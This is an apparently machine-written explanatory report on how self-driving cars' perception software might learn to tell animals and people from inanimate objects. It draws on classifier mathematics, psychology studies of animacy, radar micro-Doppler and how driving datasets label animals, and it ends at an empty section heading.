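# Can self-driving cars learn from data alone to tell animate road users from inanimate objects?

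## What a self-driving car must decide about an object

In a self-driving car, software does the steering, accelerating and braking. The software works from sensor readings, and much of it now consists of neural networks, programs that engineers train by adjusting their internal numbers until their outputs match recorded examples. The software must distinguish *animate road users* from inanimate objects. Animate road users are people and animals, such as dogs and deer, that can set off at any moment without anything pushing them, unlike a bag, a box or a statue. The question is whether a car can learn this distinction from data alone, and well enough to rely on it while driving.

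Suppose a car is doing 30 mph down a residential street at dusk, and a low grey shape sits at the kerb 40 metres ahead. It could be a dog, a full bin bag, or a discarded garden statue. The car will reach it in about three seconds. If the shape is a dog, the car should slow down now, because the dog may be in the lane before the car gets there. Otherwise the car should carry on, perhaps a little further from the kerb.

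A self-driving car cannot brake for every object. As Popular Science's *Why are ‘driverless’ cars still hitting things?* points out, a driverless car would not get far if it stopped for every small branch, so its software has to make sure that a branch is not a small dog. Hard braking is also dangerous. Sayan Mitra, an engineer at the University of Illinois, gave the magazine the example of a cooler falling off a truck on a busy highway. If the car behind brakes hard for the cooler, a tailgater may run into that car.

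### From sensors to a driving plan

In the traditional design, the *modular pipeline*, engineers build each stage separately, and each stage passes its output to the next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) gives the usual order as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control, with another layer that locates the car on a map.

The car first detects the shape at the kerb through its sensors. Cameras record colour and texture but measure distance poorly. Radar bounces radio waves off objects to measure their distance and speed, but according to Popular Science it cannot distinguish an old tyre from a living animal. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, which gives a three-dimensional outline but no colour. In the dusk scene, the sensors might record a grey patch, a cluster of points half a metre high, and a speed of zero. A dog lying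 down, a bag and a statue would all produce roughly these readings.

Perception turns these readings into objects. *Detection* finds that something is there and where it is. *Classification* assigns it to a category, such as pedestrian, vehicle or animal. *Tracking* links the object across frames. The order varies between developers. Buehler (2023) explains in *Technically Speaking* that at Motional, a robotaxi company, two networks detect objects in parallel and a tracker joins the detections over time. Another network then uses image crops of each tracked object from the last several frames to make finer distinctions, such as whether a pedestrian near a crosswalk wants to cross or is only chatting with a friend.

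The prediction module then forecasts where each object will be over the next several seconds, and this is where the label begins to matter. A bag is expected to stay in one spot, while a dog could take many paths, some of which lead into the lane. If the label keeps changing, as it did before a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the forecast changes with it. The planning module picks a speed and a path that suit the forecasts, and the control module turns these into steering and braking. In a strict pipeline, no module after classification uses the grey patch again, so if a dog is labelled as a bag, the car treats it as a bag.

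An *end-to-end driving model* merges the stages into one trained network that maps sensor input to a driving plan. Tesla made this change in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network running from camera images to the car's controls. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) distinguishes methods that leave out intermediate perception and prediction from methods that keep object detection as an auxiliary task in training. A network of the first kind has no output called "dog". It may still have learned the difference between dogs and bags, but an engineer can check only by watching how the car drives near dogs.

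Most recent end-to-end systems keep more internal structure than the name suggests. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of UniAD, an influential research model that still has parts for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, all trained to improve the final plan. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, has a similar arrangement. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast network that combines camera, lidar and radar input into a set of objects, a slower vision-language model (a network trained on large collections of images and text) that interprets unusual scenes, and a decoder that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the car's path. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo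 regards "end-to-end" as the name of a training strategy, in which the error signal travels back through every module but the modules can stay. In a car built this way, engineers can still check whether the software classified a shape at the kerb as a dog.

### What counts as animate

For driving purposes, *animate* means able to start and redirect one's own motion. An animate road user is a person or animal on or near the road that can do this. A car that counted everything alive or moving as animate would wrongly include trees, which stay in place, and rolling balls, which did not start themselves and will not change course until they hit something.

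The definition also doesn't require goals. Gao and Tang's "ladder of agency" divides agency into levels, which suits traffic well. A road version might start with a ball, which moves only when something else moves it. The next level would be anything that can set itself in motion, followed by a dog that runs at a cat because it wants the cat, and then a pedestrian who sees the car, guesses what it will do and waits. The higher levels help a great deal with prediction, since a dog with a cat across the road is a different hazard from a dog with nothing to chase. But the car has reason to slow down for any object above the ball on the ladder.

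Some philosophers would not separate these levels. Westfall, in *Perceiving Agency*, argues that seeing something as animate just is perceiving an agent and its behaviour. But that claim is about human vision, and it can be true even if a car can drive without perceiving agency. On the road, an object's abilities matter, however people see it.

Some awkward cases show where the definition works and where it needs an extra rule. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues, 2016) contains a useful comparison, the rules given to the people who labelled Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street images taken from a car.

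- A sleeping dog is animate, because the definition concerns an ability and the dog keeps its ability while it sleeps. Cityscapes applies the same logic to people: a "person" is any human who would mainly rely on their legs to move if necessary, including people who sit or stand still. It has no such rule for dogs. Animals fall into a leftover class of movable things, together with luggage and movable rubbish bins, and the dataset's official challenges leave that class out.

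- A horse and rider are two animate road users on one path, and either of them can change it. The rider may steer left while the horse shies right. In Cityscapes the human gets the label "rider" and the horse, being an animal, goes to the leftovers.

- A wheelchair user is animate and the wheelchair is not. Cityscapes again says "rider", its class for humans who rely on some device for movement. A network that had come to treat walking legs as the mark of a person would get this one wrong.

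- A parked car with a driver inside is an inanimate object containing an animate one. By convention a vehicle counts as inanimate however it moves, because the decision to move comes from the person in it. Cityscapes folds a driver seen through the window of a closed car into the label "car", so the label alone does not show whether anybody is there to pull out.

- A robot dog is the hard case. It starts and turns by itself, so on ability alone it passes. It is neither a person nor an animal, however, and the simplest ruling is to put it with the vehicles, as an inanimate thing that can nonetheless move off.

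In December 2024 a Waymo car turning right in Los Angeles hit a sidewalk delivery robot that had paused at the kerb and then driven into the turning lane. TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) reports that, according to Waymo, the software had correctly identified the robot as an inanimate object and the car braked hard before hitting it at 4 mph. Waymo added that the way its system classifies an object affects how the car behaves around it, and that the car is more cautious near children and pedestrians. The article doesn't make clear whether the label affected the collision, but it does show that the label "animate" is used for two purposes, to predict whether an object might move and to decide how much care it deserves. Dogs and children may move and also deserve extra care, but a delivery robot may move as they do and deserve no more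 care than a suitcase. A system that uses one label for both purposes will therefore get one of them wrong.

### A sheep in front of the classifier

Networks usually learn these categories through *supervised learning*. People label each object in recorded sensor data with its kind. The network produces a label for each object, a formula measures how far that label is from the human one, and the training program repeatedly makes small changes to the network's internal numbers to shrink the gap. Rare kinds need special handling because they seldom appear in ordinary driving. At Motional, Buehler writes, engineers show the network these kinds more often than they occur on the road. They then look for images on which the network is uncertain, have people label them, and train it again.

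Training normally produces a *closed-set classifier*, which must assign whatever it is shown to one of the kinds it was trained on. There can be just a few of these kinds. *Towards Camera Open-set 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2024) uses only car, pedestrian and cyclist as known kinds in its experiments on KITTI, a long-established driving dataset, and treats vans and trucks as unknown.

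Suppose a classifier has three classes, vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist, and is shown a sheep. The network computes a raw score for each class. Most classifiers turn these scores into probabilities with a formula called *softmax*, which *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) sets out. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. If the scores for the sheep are 1.0 for vehicle, 3.0 for pedestrian and 0.5 for cyclist, the calculation is as follows.

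| Kind | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 1.0 | 2.72 | 11% |
| Pedestrian | 3.0 | 20.09 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 0.5 | 1.65 | 7% |

The classifier labels the sheep a pedestrian with 82% confidence. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) notes that softmax gives a distribution over the known classes, so the percentages for the three kinds on the list must add up to 100, leaving no share for "none of these".

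The probabilities also depend only on the differences between scores. Subtracting ten from each, so that the sheep scores −9.0, −7.0 and −9.5, leaves them unchanged. A network could therefore respond very weakly to the sheep in all three categories and still assign an 82% probability to "pedestrian". The 82% means that the sheep resembles a pedestrian more than it resembles a vehicle or a cyclist, even if it doesn't look much like a pedestrian. Objects that share features with a known kind are especially prone to this problem, and *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes how classifiers give them unjustifiably high confidence.

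Mistaking the sheep for a pedestrian is fairly harmless here. Pedestrians are animate, so the car slows down, even if it then predicts that the sheep will walk like a person. With slightly different scores, the car would have classified the sheep as a vehicle, and a stationary vehicle at the roadside calls for much less caution. The same scoring could also classify a snowman as a pedestrian.

Adding a catch-all class gives the network a label for objects such as sheep, but the label doesn't show whether they are animate, since a bin bag would get it too. *Lidar Panoptic Segmentation in an Open World* (2024) mentions early lidar work that sorted tracked objects into car, cyclist, pedestrian or "other". The network also has to learn "other" from examples, and it will put a sheep in that class only if the sheep looks more like those examples than like a pedestrian.

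The sheep is one form of *out-of-distribution* input, meaning input unlike the training data. (*In-distribution* input is drawn from the same mix of objects and conditions as the training data.) It belongs to a new category, so the classifier has no correct label for it. Researchers call this *semantic shift*. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) defines it as a change in the distribution of labels, often because new categories appear. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) describes its typical form in driving as a strange object in an otherwise ordinary-looking scene.

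An input can also be unfamiliar because something of a known kind appears in new conditions, such as a pedestrian in fog when the training footage was all sunny. This is called *covariate shift*. The car meets a different mix of images than in training, but the right label for any given image stays the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) writes this as a change in P(X) with no change in P(Y|X), where X stands for the inputs and Y for the labels. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) names lighting and weather as the causes in driving.

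The two problems need different remedies. More footage of pedestrians in fog will help the car recognize them, since "pedestrian" is already on its list of labels, but no amount of pedestrian footage will give the sheep a correct label, because "sheep" isn't on the list. Both problems can occur at once, as with a sheep in fog.

### Three meanings of "data alone"

People may mean quite different things when they say a car can learn something from data alone, and the answer to this report's question depends on which they mean.

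In the narrowest sense, "data alone" means recordings from cars, with human labels, and nothing else. Few systems have fitted this description. Even the first networks that Cordts and colleagues tested on Cityscapes had trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of labelled photographs, before training on street scenes.

In a wider sense, data can be of any kind, including images and text from the internet. A car with no sheep in its driving logs may still use a network trained on images of thousands of sheep and on text about how sheep behave. Waymo took this approach when it used Google's Gemini to train its vision-language model, so that the car could draw on Gemini's general knowledge in rare situations. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle on a road where the lanes are physically clear but the sensible response is to turn round.

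In its strictest sense, "data alone" rules out all built-in structure and every hand-written rule, including a separate module for objects and a safety check on the finished plan. Among cars on the road, Tesla's single network comes closest to this. Waymo's system clearly doesn't qualify, because its software represents objects explicitly and a separate validation layer checks each path the network proposes. Most research models don't qualify either, since the modern end-to-end systems that Guan and colleagues survey retain a good deal of structure. Even Tesla's approach may not fully qualify. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common second phase of training that rewards the network for outcomes such as wider safety margins, and someone has to decide which outcomes to reward.

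Labels also make it harder to say what counts as learning from data. The Cityscapes rule about humans who would rely on their legs "if necessary" is human knowledge about who can move. Annotators applied it to thousands of images, and a network trained on those images learns from the resulting labels. Whether the network has then learned animacy from data or been told about it is partly a matter of taste. The choice between driving logs alone and data of any kind, however, determines whether a car that has never recorded a sheep has any chance of recognising one.

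### Usually right and reliable enough

A system can be right nearly all the time and still be bad at finding dogs. Two measures show this. *Recall* is the share of real objects of a given kind that the system finds. A *false alarm* is a report of an object or danger that is not there.

Suppose that a car passes 10,000 low shapes at the kerb and that 100 of them are dogs. A classifier that never says "dog" is right 99% of the time, and its recall for dogs is zero. A better one finds 95 of the 100 dogs, a recall of 95%, and mistakes 2% of the other 9,900 shapes for dogs. That makes 198 false alarms. Overall it is right about 98% of the time, slightly less often than the useless classifier, and two out of three of its dog reports are wrong. Engineers can cut the false alarms by demanding stronger evidence before the software reports a dog, but then it will miss more than five dogs. (The numbers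 are invented. The pattern appears whenever the thing that matters is rare.)

Repeated looks help less than one might expect, because misses are not independent from one frame to the next. A car that processes ten frames a second gets thirty tries in the three seconds before it reaches the shape. If each try had an independent 5% chance of missing a dog, the chance of missing it all thirty times would be practically nil. But the dog is curled up in the same pose, in the same bad light, in every frame, so whatever fooled the network in the first will probably fool it in the rest.

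Waymo says it releases new software only after its safety framework confirms "the absence of unreasonable risk", which is a judgement about consequences and sets no fixed percentage. Understanding AI observes that the company must also be able to prove its system is safe, which is hard when the system is a black box. Developers often cite the crash record as evidence. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, reports more than 170 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025, with between 82% and 92% fewer crashes than average human drivers had over the same distance in the same cities, depending on whether one counts airbag deployments, injuries or serious injuries. These are the company's own figures, and they are impressive as a measure of driving in general, but they are weak evidence of how well a car identifies an object at the kerb. A collision with a small dog will seldom set off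 an airbag or hurt a passenger, so a car could be quite bad at recognising dogs and still have a similar crash record.

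## Appearance and motion as signs of animacy

A car can learn to tell dogs from bags only if its sensor readings differ between the two. The objects may differ in how they look or how they move. Psychologists have studied both, and several have shown the same pictures to people and to image networks. Their experiments indicate roughly how much of the distinction a network learns without being taught what "animate" means.

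### What a network learns from naming objects

Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019), in *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*, started with VGG-16, an image network already trained on ImageNet to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, such as "cat" and "car". This training never requires a network to decide whether anything is animate. They gave it 960 colour pictures, half of animals or animal parts and half of inanimate objects, and recorded the 1,000 raw scores its last layer produced for each picture.

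They then trained a *linear classifier* on a compressed version of those scores. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and labels the picture "animate" if the total passes a threshold. Because this calculation is so simple, the classifier can succeed only if the network has already done most of the processing needed to tell animate from inanimate. It correctly labeled 92.2% of the pictures held back from its training, compared with 50% for guessing.

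About 40% of the kinds in ImageNet are animals, so a weighted sum can add up the scores for those kinds and subtract the scores for the rest. Once the network has learned what many animals and many objects look like, it needs little more to tell animate from inanimate. An animal that is not one of the ImageNet kinds will be classed as animate only if it looks enough like the animals that are. Thorat and colleagues note that cats are easier to recognise as animals than stingrays are, and they found that the network and people tend to have trouble with the same animals. Across 12 animals, the network's ranking from easy to hard agreed fairly well with a ranking based on human reaction times (a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order).

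An accuracy of 92.2% would also be poor for classifying shapes at the kerb. In the earlier example of 10,000 low shapes, 100 of them dogs, suppose the classifier errs equally often on animals and on objects. It would find 92 of the dogs and mistake about 770 objects for animals, so roughly one in nine of its animal detections would be right. VGG-16 is an old network, and one trained for the road would do better. Still, the experiment shows that the distinction can emerge from training on object labels, but leaves open whether it would be accurate enough for driving.

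### Mugs shaped like cows

Animals nearly always look like animals, so Thorat's result leaves open whether a network has learned what *is* an animal or only what *looks like* one. In *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) separated appearance from animacy using nine sets of three pictures. Each set had an animal, an ordinary object, and a *lookalike*, which was the same kind of object shaped like the animal. One set, for example, had a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug.

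They showed the 27 pictures to two networks trained on ImageNet, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, and calculated how differently each network responded to the two pictures in every possible pair. They then correlated these differences with two ideal patterns. If a network sorts by animacy, its response to the cow mug should be similar to its response to the ordinary mug and different from its response to the cow. If it sorts by appearance, its responses to the cow mug and the cow should be similar. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match with the pattern, and 0 means no relation.

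VGG-19 scored 0.73 for animacy and −0.04 for appearance, and GoogLeNet scored 0.55 and −0.01. People who arranged the same pictures by similarity scored 0.66 for animacy and 0.41 for appearance, so they noticed that the cow mug looked like a cow but gave more weight to its being a mug. Both networks also detected the resemblance, since they placed the cow mug nearer to the cow than to the other animals.

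In the human brain, by contrast, activity for the lookalikes was more like activity for animals than activity for ordinary objects, even while volunteers were judging whether each picture showed a living animal. Bracci and colleagues found this in the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that is important for recognising objects. They scanned 17 people and excluded one who had moved too much.

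The bias also appears very early in the brain's response to a picture. Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023), in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 30 volunteers who looked at the same pictures. About a tenth of a second after a picture appeared, the signal for a lookalike differed from the signal for an ordinary object almost as much as the signal for an animal did. Signals that reflected what the lookalike really was came later and were weaker. Even so, when Chen and colleagues asked the volunteers whether a lookalike was a living animal, 93.4% of the recorded answers were correct.

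Networks given ordinary training on object labels did not mistake a cow mug for an animal, which is encouraging for self-driving cars. But every lookalike in the set was, by design, also an everyday object such as a mug, kettle or slipper. The networks could group the cow mug with other mugs because it had so much in common with them. A car, though, is likely to meet lookalikes such as a life-size plastic deer on a lawn, where nearly everything visible except the surface matches a real deer.

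The pictures were also much easier than a view of the road. Each image given to the networks was 224 pixels square and showed a single object. A car camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view would record a dog half a metre tall at 40 metres as a patch about 23 pixels high, among parked cars and hedges. The correlation of 0.73 measures how a network arranges 27 pictures and doesn't show how often it would classify a new one correctly.

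### Where the human bias may come from

Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, tried to produce the human bias in a network. They started with AlexNet, an eight-layer image network trained on ImageNet. They retrained it in several ways and also used versions that others had trained differently. They then showed each network a new set of 99 pictures (33 animals, 33 lookalikes and 33 ordinary objects), none of which had been used in training, and checked where it placed the lookalikes. The table gives the same two correlations as before.

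| How the network was trained | Sorts by animacy | Sorts by appearance |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels only | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Retrained with lookalikes labelled as animals | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Retrained with lookalikes labelled as objects | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Retrained on animals against objects, without lookalikes | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Retrained on faces, bodies and objects | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| ImageNet with altered textures, so that shape counts for more | 0.52 | 0.07 |
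| Ecoset, a collection of kinds that matter in daily life | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, with feedback connections added | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| CLIP, a different network trained on images with text | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Only the network trained on lookalikes labelled as animals grouped them with animals. Making the network attend to shape, or to faces and bodies, did not produce this grouping. The organisers of Brain-Score, a platform that compares networks with brain recordings, tested a range of other models, which also grouped lookalikes with objects.

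Duyck and colleagues think childhood experience is the most likely source of the human bias. Infants meet many cuddly toys and animal-shaped rattles, often before they see the real animals, and adults encourage them to treat the toys as animals. Evolution could also have produced the bias, since mistaking a bush for a lion is safer than the reverse. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It shows that suitable training is enough to produce the bias in a network, and that several other plausible causes are not.

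Duyck and colleagues retrained only the network's last two layers. The network reached 93.2% accuracy on its validation pictures when lookalikes were labelled as animals and 90.9% when they were labelled as objects, so it could learn either rule. The people who write the labelling instructions therefore strongly influence whether a car treats a plastic deer as a deer. They might reasonably choose the human bias towards seeing lookalikes as animals and accept some needless braking for statues.

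CLIP's training resembles that of the vision-language models that some cars now carry. It placed the lookalikes midway between animals and objects. When Duyck and colleagues gave the nine original lookalikes to a captioning program built on CLIP, it recognised four of them as animal-shaped objects but described another as "a large owl" sitting on a table. CLIP dates from 2021 and newer models describe pictures much better, so nine captions are weak evidence about a current car. They do suggest that adding language to the training data doesn't guarantee that a model can tell a lookalike from a real animal.

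Animals also differ from objects in simpler ways, such as having more curves and different textures, and an observer might be responding to those. In *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images*, Boger and Firestone therefore used an image generator to make six pictures that each look like an animal one way up and like an object when rotated, such as a dog that becomes a boot. People searching for a target found it about 108 milliseconds faster when it was an animal among objects, or an object among animals, than when the pictures were all animals or all objects. The pictures were the same in both conditions apart from their rotation. The advantage disappeared when Boger and Firestone replaced the pictures with featureless blobs of similar outline, or with written words.

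People therefore see something beyond curves and texture, although Boger and Firestone concede that it might be the difference between natural and man-made things. They tested only people, but their pictures would also make a good test for a car's detector, because a detector that relied on fur-like texture would classify a picture the same way whichever way up it was.

Such studies usually label things as animate or inanimate by category. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026), which compares brains with image networks, counts a picture as animate if its entry in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, falls under "animal", so a coral counts as animate. A car that judges animacy by appearance makes the same two-step inference. It identifies an object's category, then relies on members of that category being able to move.

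### Dots and triangles that seem alive

Motion seems to be more direct evidence, since the car needs to determine whether an object can set itself moving. In the 1970s the Swedish psychologist Gunnar Johansson fixed small lights to people's joints and filmed them in the dark. In a still frame the lights look like scattered dots, but once the person starts walking, viewers see a walker almost immediately. Most later displays of these *point-light walkers* keep the figure in one place, as if on a treadmill, according to the review *Understanding biological motion through the lens of animate motion processing*. Viewers recognise the walker from how the dots move relative to one another.

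An object's path can produce a similar impression even when the object has no limbs. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a short film of plain geometric shapes moving around, and most viewers described characters and a story. *When shapes are more than shapes* recounts that when one triangle vibrated close to another, people saw a fight.

Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman later reduced the display to a single shape crossing an empty background. The shape looked alive if it changed speed and direction, especially if it also turned to point the way it was going. *Speed and direction changes induce the perception of animacy in 7-month-old infants* describes this work and a related experiment in which adults judged a single dot to be more animate the more it seemed to propel itself. Kawabe (2025), in *Implied object direction from eye location enhances animacy ratings*, mentions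 a type of irregular path that makes a moving object look alive to people and also sets off hunting behaviour in medaka, a small fish.

Parovel (2023), in *Perceiving animacy from kinematics*, concludes from many such studies that the impression of animacy is fast, automatic and very hard to resist. It is also wrong in nearly all of them, because neither the triangles and dots on a screen nor the target the fish hunted was alive. The point-light walker is the exception, because a real person is moving the lights.

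Gelman, Durgin and Kaufman (1995) argue in *Distinguishing Between Animates And Inanimates* against the view that seeing a certain kind of movement is enough to tell correctly whether a thing is animate. They argue that a path of motion is not sufficient, because an animal and an inanimate object can follow the same one. They add that it is not necessary either, because people can correctly classify an unfamiliar object that is standing still.

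On their account, the two classes differ in the source of the energy that moves them. An animal releases energy stored in its own body, whereas an inanimate object moves because something pushed it or because it is falling. An observer has to infer the source, using not only the object's path but also its size, shape and surface, whatever it bumps into, and which way is down. Adults tend to see a moving thing as inanimate if its path obeys Newton's laws and as animate if the path seems to break them. But to apply that test, an observer must know which forces are acting.

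It is hard to dispute that an object's path is ambiguous, since a radio-controlled car could copy almost any path a dog takes along a pavement. Gelman and colleagues also propose that people start out with rough principles about inner and outer causes of motion, which they support with experiments on infants. The ambiguity alone doesn't establish this, because a network that learned to combine an object's path with its appearance and surroundings might sort most cases correctly without any such principle, although it could not do so from paths alone.

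### What the car can measure

In psychology experiments on animacy, a moving dot has an exact position in every frame, but a car has to estimate where objects are. If its estimate of a bin's position can be off by 10 centimetres in either direction, two estimates taken a tenth of a second apart may make the bin appear to move at 2 metres per second, faster than most people walk. In the next pair, the bin may appear to stop or reverse. Unless the tracker smooths its estimates over several frames, every stationary object will appear to change speed and direction in the ways that make a dot look alive. Smoothing makes the bin appear still, but the car then takes longer to detect that a dog has started to move.

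Lidar adds information about shape. Most units measure only the positions of points, so software has to infer motion by comparing successive sweeps. In principle, this could reveal a leg swinging or a head turning, but distant objects return few points. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically, they land 14 centimetres apart at 40 metres, so a dog half a metre tall gets three or four rows of points, and its leg gets very few. *Sensing and Machine Learning for Automotive Perception* (Pandharipande, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) includes examples of snow filling the scan with false points, which makes the task harder.

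Radar measures speed more directly. When a radar wave bounces off an approaching object, it returns at a slightly higher frequency. This increase, the *Doppler shift*, equals twice the approach speed divided by the wavelength. Car radars commonly work at about 77 gigahertz, a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres, so each metre per second of approach adds about 510 hertz. Pandharipande and colleagues describe the usual processing. The radar sends a series of short signals called chirps. Software then breaks the echoes down into their frequencies, once within each chirp to get distance and once across the series to get speed. This produces a map of how much signal returned at each distance and speed.

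The parts of a walking person's body move at different speeds, so they shift the frequency of the radar echo by different amounts. If someone walks towards the radar at 1.4 metres per second, the torso gives a shift of about 720 hertz, once the software has subtracted the car's own motion. A foot on the ground gives no shift, and the same foot swinging forward at perhaps 4 metres per second gives about 2,050 hertz. The echo therefore spreads out around the torso's frequency and narrows again with every step. Engineers call this pattern *micro-Doppler*, which is something like a radar version of the point-light walker. A trotting dog's pattern comes from four legs and has a quicker rhythm. A box on a trolley gives a steady line, with a constant spread from the wheels, because the top of a rolling wheel moves forward at twice the trolley's speed while the bottom is momentarily at rest.

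A classifier can learn these patterns from labelled recordings, just as it learns pictures, but whether the patterns are present depends on the situation. Radar registers only motion towards or away from it. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb and walks across the car's path at 80 degrees to the line of sight, the torso's frequency shift falls from 720 hertz to about 125, and the shifts from the limbs shrink in proportion. The pattern is therefore weakest for people walking into the lane. The car also has little time to observe it, since a full walking cycle of two steps takes about a second, a third of the time the car had before it reached the shape at the kerb.

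### A mannequin, a bag and a deer

If a shop worker pushes a clothed mannequin along the road on a trolley, the mannequin's appearance is misleading. It has the outline of a person, so a closed-set classifier will almost certainly label it a pedestrian. Its motion is more informative, because its limbs stay still and the only rhythm of steps in the radar return comes from the worker behind it.

A lack of limb movement does not show that a human shape is an object, because people standing on electric scooters or sitting in powered wheelchairs also move with still limbs. The path of motion can be equally ambiguous, since a mannequin rolling down a hill and a cyclist coasting down it both follow paths that obey Newton's laws. Any rule strict enough to exclude the mannequin would also exclude some real people. It is much safer for the car to treat the mannequin as a person, and anyone pushing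 the mannequin needs that caution anyway.

The motion of a plastic bag in the wind is a misleading sign of animacy. The bag starts, swerves, stops and starts again, and similar changes of speed and direction made Tremoulet and Feldman's moving shapes look alive. It may also rise, and *Life is in motion (through a chick’s eye)* cites a finding that adults judge an upward-moving shape to be more animate than one moving down. In lidar data, the bag's outline changes from sweep to sweep, as an animal's does. If the bag reflects enough radar to be detected, its flapping will produce a spread of Doppler shifts, though without the regular rhythm of walking.

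When wind blows a bag along the kerb, no sensor on the car measures that wind. But if nearby leaves and litter are moving the same way at the same moments, wind is a good explanation for the bag's motion too. A network trained on sequences of whole scenes could learn to use this cue, but one that receives each object's track separately could not. In good light, the camera image may be enough, because a crumpled bag seldom looks much like a dog. At dusk, a white bag and a small white dog may both appear as a pale patch that moves in bursts.

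A car can't use speed to tell a standing deer from a signpost, because both are tracked at zero speed and their radar returns have the same Doppler shift. The deer is breathing, and radar can detect breathing in some settings. Pandharipande and colleagues describe systems that measure the breathing and heart rate of people inside the cabin, but body movements disturb the readings even though those people are about a metre from the sensor and travelling with it. Detecting the breathing of a deer 40 metres away from a moving car is far harder.

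That leaves appearance, which is often enough. People recognise stationary deer from photographs, and so do networks that have learned what deer look like. From a distance, though, a real deer and a plastic one on the same verge may produce nearly identical sensor readings. If the readings don't differ, more training won't help the car tell them apart. The car can use the surroundings, since a deer on a plinth is probably a statue, or it can wait for the deer to move, by which time it may be too late to brake. Otherwise it has to treat both as real deer.

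## Animals in driving data

A network that recognises a motionless deer by its appearance must have learned from pictures of deer. If it trains on driving logs, whether it gets such pictures depends on what the cars recorded and what people labelled. Outsiders can check this only for the datasets that companies and universities publish.

### Which datasets label animals

Most published datasets come with a *benchmark*, an official test that compares systems on recordings held back from training. A benchmark usually scores only some of the labelled categories, and researchers tend to build systems for those. The table shows how seven widely used datasets handle animals.

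| Dataset | Label that an animal gets | Does the main benchmark score it? |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | None | No |
| Cityscapes | A leftover class, shared with luggage and movable bins | No |
| nuScenes | "Animal" | No |
| Waymo Open | None among its 3D boxes | No |
| Argoverse 2 | "Dog" for dogs, "animal" for the rest | Dogs only |
| BDD100K | None among its boxes | No |
| Mapillary Vistas | "Ground animal" or "bird" | Yes |

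Driving datasets differ greatly in how many kinds of object they label. In *Argoverse 2*, Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) count three kinds in KITTI, four in Waymo Open and 23 in nuScenes, though the nuScenes benchmark uses only ten. The Argoverse 2 dataset has 30, and its benchmark uses 26.

Leaving an animal unlabelled in the training images harms a detector more than having no images of the animal. Training normally treats every area without a labelled box as background and penalises the network for reporting an object there. If an unlabelled dog appears in a KITTI recording, the network learns to report nothing where the dog is.

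Benchmarks can also hide failures by merging categories. Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* that the nuScenes benchmark combines adults, children, police officers and construction workers into "pedestrian" and ignores strollers. The merged groups are all people, so combining them doesn't affect whether they count as animate. But most of them are adults, so a detector could do very badly on children and still get a good pedestrian score.

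These may not be the right categories for driving. In *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, Mori, Brown and Peters (2023) used German traffic law to work out which objects a car has to treat differently. The resulting categories only partly matched those in the datasets. For instance, a car may have to yield to traffic participants but not to wild animals. Mori and colleagues also added categories for safety, including one for objects that may move erratically, such as animals and children. The datasets instead label objects by kind and don't record whether a dog is on a leash. A network has to learn animacy from those labels, as the ImageNet networks did, but with far fewer kinds of animal, since most driving datasets have one animal label or none.

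### How many dogs are in 6,000 boxes

Wilson and colleagues set out to include enough rare objects to train and test a detector, and each of the 26 scored kinds has at least 6,000 labelled boxes. But the number of boxes greatly overstates the number of different dogs, because each dog is labelled ten times a second while it is in view. A dog that stays in view for a whole 15-second scene accounts for 150 boxes, so 40 such dogs would be enough to reach 6,000. Most dogs are probably in view for less time, so there may well be more than 40. *MsSVT++* (2024), which describes a lidar detector, follows earlier work in leaving dogs and wheelchairs out of its Argoverse 2 results because there are too few of them.

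The recordings also come from six American cities: Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and Washington. Their streets have many dogs but few cattle, and even a recorded deer would fall under the unscored "animal" label.

Self-driving companies hold far more driving data than they publish. The 1,000 labelled scenes in Argoverse 2 total a little over four hours. Wilson and colleagues deliberately kept these recordings no larger than those of nuScenes and Waymo Open, because many academic groups can't handle bigger files. Waymo's cars have driven 170 million miles without a driver, which would take 8.5 million hours at an average of 20 mph. Nobody outside the companies can count the animals in their private logs, so results on public data may understate what a robotaxi can recognise.

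### What average precision measures

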